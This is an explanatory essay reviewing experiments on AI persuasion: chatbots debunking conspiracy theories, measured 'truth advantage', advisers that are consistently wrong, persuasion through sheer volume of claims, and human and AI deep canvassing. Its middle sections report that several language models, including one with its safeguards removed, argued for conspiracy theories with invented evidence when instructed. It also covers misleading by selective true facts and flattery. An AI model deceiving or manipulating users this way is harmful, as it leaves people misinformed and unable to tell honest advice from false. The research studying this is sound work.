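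### Why the conversations work

A chatbot could change minds by offering good evidence, but it could also do so by flattering people, wearing them down with long answers, or benefiting from a belief that computers are neutral. To separate these explanations, *Just the facts*, a working paper from the same team, tested eight versions of the debunking dialogue with GPT-4 on 1,297 people. The effect held up in most versions. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) look back on this work in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* and identify relevant facts and evidence as the key ingredient.

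Participants who felt persuaded gave the same explanation, overwhelmingly citing the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*. I give this less weight than the comparison of eight versions, because people are poor judges of how their own attitudes change, as the death penalty experiments showed, and hardly anyone would report that flattery had persuaded them.

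The chatbot's effect doesn't seem to depend on people knowing it is an AI. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that it also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human expert. Their experiment, which first appeared as *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, had 955 participants, some of whom described an unfounded belief that wasn't a conspiracy theory. A separate team in the Netherlands and Germany went further. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) concluded that chatbots succeed despite being seen as AI. This would fit with the larger effects Costello and colleagues found among people who trusted AI.

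In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics and toward the consensus among academic economists. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. Ben had the same problem with the health agency. Evidence may account for most of the persuasion in these experiments partly because few participants had a particular reason to distrust the chatbot. An assistant that a church or a political party had spent years warning people about would start at a disadvantage.

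### When few facts are available

If debunking depends mainly on evidence, it should be much harder when there is little evidence to offer. The two experiments on political shootings tested this. Costello, Rabb and colleagues ran the first 3 to 11 days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives. Within a week of the attack, half of Americans had heard that it was staged, and 11 per cent believed it. The second ran 6 to 8 days after Charlie Kirk's death, when somewhat more was known. The researchers used newer models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to New Atlas.

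The chatbot lowered people's confidence in their own theory by 7.0 points in the first experiment and 7.5 in the second, relative to the control group. This is about half the effect on older conspiracy theories, for which people have had decades to assemble the evidence. The comparison is rough because the models and the length of the conversations also differed. Republicans initially believed the theories more strongly than Democrats, but there was no reliable sign that the chatbot worked better on one party than the other.

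The most informative result in these experiments is that people who read the fact sheet moved only about one point more than the control group. Facts could still change minds, because a general list may not address a person's own reasons for a belief. Someone who thinks the Secret Service left a roof unguarded on purpose may find nothing about that roof on the fact sheet, whereas the chatbot has to respond to that claim. Evidence seems to matter when it addresses the reasons a person actually has, which fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning.

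The conversations after the attempt on Trump suggest that a chatbot can weaken belief in a conspiracy theory even when it has few facts to use. Costello, Rabb and colleagues found that the chatbot relied less on evidence and argument than in earlier debates about classic conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution while so little was known, asked people what would support or undermine their suspicions, and told them to look for credible sources. Belief fell by about as much as it did in the Kirk experiment, where the chatbot argued mostly from evidence. But because the researchers didn't assign these strategies at random, nobody can say which of them worked.

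People who lose confidence in a conspiracy theory don't necessarily accept the official account. After the assassination attempt on Trump, the conversations produced no detectable increase in trust in the official explanation, perhaps because hardly any official explanation existed. In the Kirk experiment, trust rose by about 5 points compared with the control group.

To see whether the effects lasted, the researchers asked the same people about a later event. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, a gunman was found hiding on his property. Participants who had been through the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about this second incident would stay hidden from most people. If 50 per cent of the other participants thought so, about 32 per cent of the debunking group would have. In the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, 872 returning participants answered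 questions about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, and the debunking group was no less conspiratorial about it than the others. Their belief in conspiracy theories in general was 3.3 points lower, but the margin of error was almost as large as that difference.

The Kirk follow-up was preregistered and the original Trump experiment wasn't, so its weaker result probably deserves more weight. Neither follow-up shows whether people kept their new view of the event they had discussed. The good evidence for a lasting effect comes from the 2024 study.

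The team has since applied the method to subjects closer to everyday advice. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues report in *Dialogues on Democracy* that conversations tailored to people's beliefs reduced inaccurate beliefs about stolen elections. In *Human-AI dialogue research*, Rand, Pennycook and Costello list working papers on climate change scepticism and HPV vaccination, and describe the vaccine dialogues as effective at addressing parents' concerns. Parents with fewer concerns may still not get their children vaccinated, so the vaccination rate would be a more telling measure.

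### Whether the underlying needs remain

The psychologist Robbie Sutton has objected that a chatbot's arguments against a conspiracy theory don't remove the needs that partly lead people to believe it. Suggested needs, listed in Undark, include an explanation for a distressing event, a sense of control when life is uncertain, and a community. For example, a man who made all his friends in a group that investigates the moon landings would still have no friends outside it after a chatbot refuted the theory.

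Costello and colleagues reply that their results count against psychological needs as the main cause of such beliefs. Many committed believers changed their views, although the AI mostly offered evidence and other explanations and made little attempt to meet any psychological need. The researchers also argue that a change that lasts two months and spreads to other beliefs looks like the result of serious thought. They accept that needs may still play some part in why people adopt and keep such beliefs.

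Their evidence is strongest against the version of the objection that says people need some conspiracy theory or other. If that were true, those who gave one up should have gone back to it or relied more on their others, but over two months they did neither, on average. The researchers didn't measure loneliness or a sense of control before and after, though, so they can't say whether anyone was worse off. The small effect on people who considered their theory extremely important is also roughly what Sutton would expect, although these people may have known more arguments for it.

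The claim that unmet needs don't make most believers immune to evidence therefore seems right. But it doesn't address Sutton's point about what the person is left with, which matters more to an assistant that is supposed to care about its user than to an experimenter who will never meet the person again.

### From the experiment to an everyday assistant

MIT Sloan, the business school where Costello and Rand carried out the 2024 study, suggested that the same approach could in theory work on "any number of beliefs based on poor evidence". An assistant in ordinary use would face several difficulties that the experiments removed.

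The participants were paid, as in most such experiments. Costello and colleagues think it "quite unlikely that all, or even many, entrenched believers" would choose to talk to such a chatbot. They also note that their sample may not include the most committed people, such as those who go to conspiracy events. People who name a theory in answer to a survey question may never have lost friends because of it.

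Paid participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear. The control group doesn't remove this problem, because someone who has just read three long rebuttals can guess the hoped-for answer, while someone who has been chatting about firefighters can't. Two results suggest that politeness isn't the main explanation. People who read the fact sheet could have made the same guess, but their beliefs hardly changed. In the 2024 study, the effect was just as large two months later, when participants had less reason to be polite to a chatbot.

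The experiments gave the model a written statement of what the person believed and why, as well as the instruction to persuade. An everyday assistant might learn that a user believes an election was stolen only from a passing remark in a request for help with a letter, and it would have to ask about the user's reasons before it could respond to them. The user might find the questions intrusive, or might answer them more readily than someone new to the assistant would, if it had been useful to them for a year. We can't learn which is more likely from an experiment with a single short conversation.

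An assistant also risks more than DebunkBot does by arguing with a user. The participants in these studies talked to the chatbot about one subject and then left, but a user who resents an argument about vaccines may also stop asking the assistant about their medication. But the assistant doesn't need to change a user's mind in eight minutes. It could answer one objection now and another months later, which might suit the people who moved by only 5.8 points.

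Nearly all the beliefs tested in these experiments were factual claims that evidence could count against. The largest gap is that no trial seems to have used an AI to argue people out of a religious or moral belief. Rand, Pennycook and Costello's list contains no study of religion. The closest item on it may be a working paper on deep canvassing, in which campaigners try to soften people's attitudes through long, non-judgemental conversations.

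If debunking works because the evidence is tailored to the person, it should work better on beliefs about the age of the Earth than on belief in God. A chatbot could ask a member of the pessimist's Christian community why they think the Earth is young, and answer with what geologists know about the rocks the person had in mind. It might also weaken someone's faith with philosophical arguments, but we can infer little from the experiments on UFOs and stolen elections about how often it would succeed.

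Even belief in a young Earth may be harder to change than it looks. The believers in the 2024 study could change their minds in private, on a slider that nobody they knew would see. A person whose parents, spouse and employer all belong to the same church couldn't keep such a change private for long. The closest measurement we have for such people is the 5.8-point change among participants who considered their theory extremely important.

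## Experiments on whether AI persuasion favours the truth

In the debunking experiments, the AI almost always argued for the conclusion that the evidence supports. It may have succeeded because true claims are easier to argue for, or just because language models argue well. If people are easier to move toward the truth than away from it, beliefs should improve on balance even if some assistants mislead their users. Otherwise, the effect on beliefs will depend on what assistants argue for, so optimists have to worry about who runs them.

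The extra persuasive effect of arguing for a true claim, compared with arguing for a false one, is a truth advantage. To measure it, researchers have to make some of the models argue for falsehoods:

truth advantage = (movement toward the truth when the AI argues for it) − (movement away from the truth when the AI argues against it)

### The same theories argued both ways

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, gave reasons for and against it, and rated their confidence in it. Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 could continue, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways that would have confounded the comparison. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. An automated fact-check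 rated 91 per cent of the theories false and 2 per cent true, so arguing for the theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, had retrained to refuse almost no requests. The researchers told the model it could invent evidence. Participants' belief in the theory started at 55 on average. It fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when the model argued for it. The difference in size between these changes is well within the margin of error, so on average there was no sign of a truth advantage.

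The changes were spread differently, however. Belief moved by 40 points or more for 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory, but for only 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. The misleading model convinced many people that there might be some truth in the theory. The debunking model changed fewer people's minds, but some of them gave the theory up almost completely. This pattern is more favourable to the optimist's forecast of deconversions than the averages are. The researchers noticed it only after the fact, but it appeared again in the fourth experiment.

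People also liked the misleading model more. They gave it 6.2 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.1 for the debunking model, and they rated its arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative. They thought the two were about equally unbiased. This may be because the participants had picked theories they found partly credible, which the misleading model supported and the debunking model challenged. The ratings were similar in the second experiment. But in a pooled analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the model followed its instructions, participants rated the debunking model higher. These results are hard to reconcile, so the ratings are weaker evidence than the changes in belief.

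The standard version of GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, was no safer. In the second experiment, with 814 people, it argued for the conspiracy theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where the researchers had told it to. Belief in the theory rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.9 when the model argued against it. One participant began 49 per cent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The model supplied invented evidence, and the participant ended the conversation 99 per cent sure.

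Afterwards, everyone who had talked to a misleading model read a notice that it might have used false information, then had a second conversation in which a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this second conversation lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant with the chemicals theory ended at 10 per cent belief.

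This is encouraging, but the conditions favoured the correction. It came within minutes, from a model that had the whole transcript and the misleading model's instructions, and the researchers had just told participants that they had probably heard falsehoods. Somebody misled by a chatbot at home would rarely get any of this. Because the correction came so soon, the experiments also can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without it.

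People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, and frequent AI users changed theirs less. Religiosity, politics and age had no reliable effect. So religious people do not seem harder to persuade in general, although these conversations were about conspiracy theories, not their faith.

### Telling the model to be accurate

The third experiment, with 818 people, repeated the second with one main change. Instead of allowing the model to invent evidence, the researchers told it to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. The debunking model remained about as effective as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but the model arguing for the conspiracy now raised belief by only about 4.6 points. Costello and colleagues had not preregistered this experiment separately and call its results exploratory, but the effect is large and the design otherwise matched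 the one they had registered.

The instruction worked partly by changing what the model did. The model didn't promote the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to, and it often ended up arguing against the theory after it started listing accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Even when the model did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64 per cent as large as without the instruction. The share of its supporting claims that were plainly false fell from 23 to 6 per cent.

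A model can mislead while saying almost nothing false, by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out the context that explains them. Psychologists call this paltering. For example, an assistant could truthfully tell a worried parent that many children show the first signs of autism soon after a vaccination, without mentioning that the signs tend to appear at about that age with or without one. Among the misleading conversations in the first two experiments, the quarter with the most accurate claims still raised belief by about 11 points. A rule that only requires each sentence to be accurate would therefore still allow a good deal of deception.

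In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people each talked to one of four leading models of the time, which the researchers again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 nearly always promoted the conspiracy theory when told to. GPT-5.2 did so in only 21 per cent of conversations. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and sometimes it refused. As a result, belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Only 3.6 per cent of its supporting claims were false, compared with 41 per cent for Claude, 82 per cent for Grok and 89 per cent for Gemini. Developers can evidently build a capable model that is very hard to get to lie about conspiracy theories, but most had not done so by early 2026.

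### How many conversations have to be on the right side

Some simple arithmetic shows how much these differences could matter. Suppose that someone instructs the model to argue the true side in some share of all conversations and the false side in the rest. Beliefs become more accurate on average if the total movement toward the truth is larger than the total movement away from it. The two are equal when:

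share arguing the true side = rise ÷ (rise + fall)

where the rise is how much belief in the conspiracy increases when the model has to argue for it, and the fall is how much belief decreases when it has to argue against it. In the first experiment this comes to 13.6 ÷ (13.6 + 12.1), or about 53 per cent. With the accuracy instruction it comes to about 29 per cent.

| Model in the experiments by Costello and colleagues | Rise (points) | Fall (points) | Share needed |
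|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 53% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary version | 11.9 | 12.9 | 48% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 39% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 53% |

The accuracy instruction lowers the share from about 48 to 29 per cent compared with the ordinary version of GPT-4o, which is the fairest comparison because it is the same model. Even at the least favourable end of both margins of error, the share with the instruction is only about 43 per cent. The differences among the newer models are less certain because each model talked to fewer people. We don't need a share for GPT-5.2, because belief in the conspiracy fell whichever side it had to argue.

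This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that every theory is false, that everyone starts out as undecided as the participants, that each person has one conversation with no correction afterwards, and that changes in belief fade at the same rate in both directions. It also assumes that honest and dishonest chatbots reach the same sort of people. That would not hold in the pessimist's future, because believers would choose the chatbot that doesn't challenge their religion.

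The same calculation applies to an honest assistant, which chooses its own side and so argues for the truth about as often as it is right. If it were right 90 per cent of the time, and as convincing when mistaken as the model in the first experiment, it would improve beliefs by 0.9 × 12.1 − 0.1 × 13.6, or about 9.5 points per conversation. Despite this average gain, one user in ten would come away worse informed. An instruction to be accurate would not help that user, because the assistant would not detect its own mistake.

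### What people would say in public

The newer models changed beliefs about equally well in both directions, but debunking had more effect on what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After a debunking conversation, the share of people who would publicly post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Promoting the theory raised the share who would post in favour by about 9 points with Claude or Grok, which could be chance, and had no clear effect with Gemini. In conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking changed posts about three times as much as promoting the theory did.

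This held even for people whose private belief hadn't moved in the direction the model argued for. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about sharing claims that might be false because doing so could damage their reputation. If so, true claims may have an advantage in what people say even when they have none in what people believe, and a false theory would spread less than the changes in belief imply.

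That explanation is less comforting for someone in a community that teaches a young Earth, where doubting that teaching would damage their reputation. The same caution that stops an American adult from posting about chemicals in the sky could stop a church member from admitting what an assistant has convinced them of.

### Whether people learn which adviser to trust

Even if people can't spot a false claim, they might notice over time that an adviser is often wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic, probability and general knowledge, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first four conversations, the adviser was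 always right, right half the time, or always wrong, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

In the first experiment, participants talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, 95 per cent of people accepted its answer if it had been right every time before, compared with 61 per cent if it had been wrong every time. In the second experiment, nobody told the participants the correct answers, and the difference disappeared, with the figures at 90 and 89 per cent respectively.

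Those last questions were the ones people felt least sure about, so giving in was perhaps reasonable. The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test because the last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, 48 per cent of people gave up their correct answer when the adviser had been wrong in all four earlier conversations, and 38 per cent did when it had been right in all four, a gap that could easily be random variation. Only about 3 per cent would have switched by chance. With feedback, 21 per cent gave up their correct answer to the adviser that had always been wrong, compared with 67 per cent for the one that had always been right.

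The participants could recognise some bad arguments. In the earlier conversations of the third experiment, those without feedback accepted the adviser's answer 81 per cent of the time when it was true and 48 per cent when it was false. But they didn't trust the adviser less after rejecting several false answers. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Even participants who knew that the adviser had often been wrong couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

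Users rarely get feedback of this kind on contested beliefs. After a conversation about the age of the Earth, for example, the user isn't told who was right. They would have to rely on other sources, which they may already distrust, as Ben distrusts the health agency.

Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record couldn't distort the comparison, and found a truth advantage that grew with people's confidence. The adviser was about 1 percentage point more likely to succeed with a true answer than with a false one when people were 50 per cent confident, and about 17 points more likely when they were 90 per cent confident. This fits the conspiracy experiments, in which people were undecided and there was no truth advantage on average.

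The gap arose because confidence made people harder to persuade when they were right, but had much less effect when they were wrong. The researchers' model predicts that the adviser would talk 77 per cent of people out of a wrong answer they were 90 per cent sure of. This may not hold for contested beliefs, where changing your mind can lose you friends. One of the questions was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it were shrunk to the same size. The students also had no money at stake, and the researchers measured their answers straight after the conversation.

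The model may have argued better for the true answers only because they were also the answers it would have given if simply asked. If so, the truth advantage would vanish wherever its training had taught it something false. The AI adviser also sometimes abandoned its assigned position. Across the four experiments, it did so in 8 per cent of the conversations where it had to argue for a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where it had to argue for a true one. Without those conversations, the overall truth advantage falls just short of statistical significance, although the link with confidence remains.

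The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The human advisers succeeded 65 per cent of the time with a true answer and 33 per cent with a false one, while GPT-5 succeeded 78 and 63 per cent of the time. The gap between true and false answers was therefore 32 percentage points for people and 15 for GPT-5. This difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, the truth has less of an advantage when the persuader is an AI than when it is a person. Of the strategies the researchers identified in the conversations, flattery had the strongest link with success, but they had not assigned it at random, so it may not have caused the success.

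### Persuasion by quantity

The studies of political persuasion help explain why listeners are such a weak filter. The largest is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, 2025), the British research that Simon described. It tested 19 language models with 76,977 people across 707 political issues. The researchers varied the models' size, training, instructions and information about the person to see which made them more persuasive.

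Information about the person made little difference. Giving the model people's earlier opinions, or training it on data that included their age, gender and politics, added about 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. This is compatible with the conspiracy experiments, where a tailored conversation worked and a general fact sheet hardly did, because a model that has no information about a person at the start can still respond to what they write. In the *Science* study, a written message from GPT-4.5 had an effect of 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model was 3.6 points more persuasive.

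Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Instructions and later training mattered more. The researchers tried eight sets of instructions, including telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values and deep canvassing. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, adding 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

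They also built a second model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot produced at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the second model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Nothing in the procedure checked whether a reply was true. For the open-source models, this selection added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3.

Hackenburg and colleagues then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. One possible reason is that a model that has to produce more and more evidence runs out of good evidence and then offers worse evidence. A company that trains an assistant to be as convincing as possible, even for good ends, should expect it to say more false things unless the company also trains it not to.

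The election experiments that *Nature* published in 2025 found a similar problem with accuracy. In the United States, Canada and Poland, the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for their opponents. A voter who talked to only one chatbot could not compare its claims with those of the other.

The effect of quantity is clearest in experiments that compared AI with human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, mostly about British policy. The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

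The AI changed opinions by about 14 points, 6.0 points more than the debaters did, although they had time to prepare and could win £1,000. The researchers then gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments, but they still fell 4.1 points short of it. The canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, fell 5.9 points short. In a separate experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence.

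The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words every minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also reduced the number of checkable claims the AI made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive they were, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might look like a strong case. More claims also make it more likely that one of them is the argument a particular person needed to hear. The last explanation fits best with the weak effect of the fact sheet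 in the conspiracy experiments.

The researchers also asked participants whether the persuader had lied or made things up. Their answers were almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

Most of this persuasion wore off. When the researchers questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the *Science* study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, slightly less than the half Rand mentioned. The effects of the 2024 conspiracy dialogues lasted better, but nobody followed those participants for longer than two months. A single conversation about policy seems to have very little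 effect after a year, whether or not what the AI said was true. An assistant that people talk to every day could keep renewing the effect, but no experiment has tested this.

### Where the honesty has to come from

These experiments support the pessimist's comparison of an honest chatbot trying to change someone's religion with a dishonest one trying to get their money. The two often look the same to the user. Both offer a long, fluent list of claims, and the user can't reliably tell which list is true or which chatbot deserves trust. Refusing to argue with any unfamiliar chatbot is therefore a fairly sensible precaution, even though it also excludes the honest ones.

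People who talked to a misleading model and then to a corrective one ended up less convinced of the conspiracy than they were at the start, so an honest chatbot may still succeed after a misleading one. If people talk to several assistants and most are honest, the honest ones may well undo the harm done by the others. But users can't make most assistants honest by preferring the ones that sound honest.

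Honesty therefore has to come from the people who train and instruct the assistant. An assistant can mislead with true sentences, so an aligned one would have to do more than make each sentence accurate. It would have to ask whether the user would still draw the same conclusion after hearing what it left out. It would also have to say how sure it is, since a user is unlikely to catch its honest mistakes.

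This kind of honesty seems to reduce a truthful assistant's influence only a little. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be accurate, the effect of debunking fell from 12.9 to 11.0 points, a difference that could be due to chance, while the effect of promoting conspiracies fell by more than half. An assistant could also help its users judge it better by sending them to sources they can check. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to distrust a bad adviser once they found out it had been wrong. But the researchers gave them the correct answers automatically and within minutes, and few users would check an assistant's answers that often.

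## Experiments on empathy, warmth and flattery

The chatbots in these experiments changed minds mostly by making many relevant claims, which takes knowledge and speed but not much emotional intelligence. The optimist's assistant would also understand its users and care about them. That might help with people who barely respond to facts, such as the believers who considered their conspiracy theory extremely important. The most careful tests of this idea come from doorstep conversations between people.

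### Deep canvassing between people

In deep canvassing, a campaigner talks to a voter for about ten minutes and tries to change how the voter feels about a group of people. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, describe the steps:

1. The canvasser knocks unannounced, asks for the voter's view on a policy, and asks what they see as the considerations on each side.
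2. The two exchange stories. In conversations about immigration, the canvasser talks about an immigrant they know and asks about a time when someone showed the voter compassion when they really needed it.
3. The canvasser listens with interest and expresses no disapproval, even of hostile remarks.
4. The canvasser asks questions that let the voter draw their own conclusions from the stories.
5. Only then does the canvasser address common misconceptions and explain their own view. They finish by asking whether the conversation changed the voter's mind, and why.

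The theory is that people resist persuasion partly to protect their self-image. Giving in means admitting a mistake, and may feel like being manipulated. Arguments also invite counterarguments. Someone who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population can reply that immigrants will still compete for jobs, but a story about a neighbour is harder to argue with.

Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested the method in Miami, where the county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people. They had reason to be careful, because *Science* had just retracted another team's article on canvassing by the same Los Angeles organisation. They recruited voters by post for an apparently unrelated series of surveys, then randomly assigned some to a conversation about transgender people and others to one about recycling. Canvassers reached 501 voters across the two groups.

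The conversations raised people's warmth toward transgender people by about 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale. For comparison, Americans' warmth toward gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The effect lasted at least three months and appeared among both Democrats and Republicans. The conversations also raised support for the law by about a third of a point on a scale from −3 to 3, once the survey defined "transgender". An attack advertisement lowered support both among voters who had the conversations and among those who hadn't, but it didn't close the gap between the two groups.

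Nothing in the surveys linked them to the canvassing visit, so voters had less reason than participants in the chatbot experiments to give the answers the researchers hoped for. This makes the canvassing results unusually trustworthy, although the effects are smaller than those of the debunking dialogues.

### Which part of the conversation works

Three later trials, with 6,869 voters in all, tested which parts of the method matter. In the first, about unauthorised immigrants, Kalla and Broockman compared the full conversation with a shorter version that left out the exchange of stories but kept the arguments and the correction of misconceptions. A third group had a one-minute chat about something else.

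Averaged over surveys that ran until about four and a half months later, the full conversation made attitudes more favourable by 0.08 standard deviations. The shorter version had an effect of 0.02, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. An effect of 0.08 is small. A random person from the full-conversation group would be more favourable than a random person from the comparison group about 52 times in 100. The Miami trial had an effect of 0.16 standard deviations on the same measure. These figures count everyone who came to the door, including people who refused to talk. Among those who started the conversation, the effects were about 0.12 for immigration and 0.22 in Miami.

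The stories might have helped only by making the conversation longer, since the full version took 11 minutes and the shorter one took 5. The second trial, which was about transgender people, makes this less likely. Some canvassers only showed voters a video of other people telling their stories, while others also exchanged their own stories with voters. Each version had an effect of 0.08. In the third trial, canvassers exchanged stories by phone and the effect was 0.04.

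Kalla and Broockman (2021), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, then removed individual parts of the exchange. The effect was no smaller when voters were not asked to compare a group's experience with one of their own, although this step had seemed central to the method. Hearing about the experiences of people in the group was enough to produce the effect.

Listening well seems to do less to change minds than its reputation suggests. In *Listen for a change?*, a 2025 field experiment, 1,485 Americans had ten-minute video calls about unauthorised immigration with trained canvassers (The Varsity, *Can listening make you more persuasive*, 2025). The researchers randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story and, separately, whether the canvasser listened well. Good listening made people more trusting and less defensive, but did not clearly make the canvasser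 more persuasive. Roni Porat, one of the researchers, says of listening in BFHU's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* (2025) that "its role in changing minds may be more limited than previously thought".

This counts against the idea that people give up a view once someone has properly heard them out, but listening could still be useful to an assistant. If it makes people more trusting, it may also make them more willing to stay in a conversation or come back later. Participants in a video study have already agreed to the call, whereas about 30 per cent of the voters whom canvassers reached for the full immigration conversation didn't finish it. A good listener can also use what they hear to choose what to say next, but an experiment that assigns the story separately from the listening probably leaves little room for that.

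### AI systems that use stories and values

An AI system could hold millions of these conversations, but it has no immigrant relatives to talk about, and an honest one could not invent them. The video result suggests that it could tell true stories about other people instead.

In the working paper *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues tested deep canvassing by a language model on 1,108 American adults, with a control group that talked to the model about smartphones. Prejudice against undocumented immigrants fell by 0.12 standard deviations, and support for policies that favour these immigrants rose by 0.14. Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, people who had discussed immigration were still 2.6 points less prejudiced on a 0 to 100 scale. The immediate effect is about as large as the effect the human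 canvassers had on people who started the conversation, although the measures differ.

In the transcripts, people's views changed most in conversations where the AI asked about their experience of immigration, they said they had none, and the AI then told them about a particular immigrant. Exchanges that only gave information did not predict change. But the researchers did not randomise these sequences, and people who know no immigrants may simply be easier to influence on the subject.

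In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) tried to match the argument to each person's values. They randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to talk to GPT-4o about transgender rights or to go straight to the final questions. Beforehand, everyone filled in a questionnaire about how much weight they gave to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers gave GPT-4o these answers and instructed it to persuade, show empathy and avoid arguing. For example, it might tell someone who valued loyalty about families who had stood by a transgender relative.

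Warmth toward transgender people rose by 4 to 5 points straight after the conversation, depending on the method of analysis. A week later, the effect was smaller and no longer reliably different from zero. The immediate result may also be biased, because about 12 per cent of people assigned to the conversation dropped out, compared with 1.5 per cent of the control group, and people who disliked the topic may have been the most likely to leave. On the most pessimistic assumption about who left, the conversation could have lowered warmth by 2 points.

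The model also wasn't very good at matching its arguments to people's values. Fairness was its main theme in about nine conversations out of ten, whatever the person cared about. It used both of a person's top two values in 36 per cent of conversations and neither in 16 per cent. Closer matches were associated with larger immediate gains in warmth, but not with larger gains a week later. Because no group heard a generic argument, the experiment can't show whether the matching had any effect.

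A more surprising claim about stories comes from Sheen (2025), in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo. GPT-3.5 argued for legal kidney markets, which most economists support and most of the public doesn't. It used one of four styles: utilitarian arguments about the overall good, deontological arguments about moral duties, emotional appeals, or stories. A control group wrote a paragraph about their own view. The experiment began with 632 people, and all four styles worked at first, shifting attitudes by about half a point on average on a nine-point scale. After seven weeks, only the stories still had a statistically significant effect:

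| Style | Standardised change after seven weeks | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.22 | 0.045 |
| Utilitarian | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Emotional | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Deontological | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Control group | 0.04 | 0.72 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the true effect were zero, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05. The p-value for the stories is just below 0.05 and the one for the utilitarian arguments is just above it, but their effects are nearly the same size. Sheen found no significant difference at seven weeks among the conditions, or between the four AI groups combined and the control group. Even if none of the conversations had a lasting effect, at least one of four such tests would come out significant about 19 per cent of the time. The result for the stories is therefore very weak evidence that their effects last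 longer than those of other arguments.

### Asking questions without giving reasons

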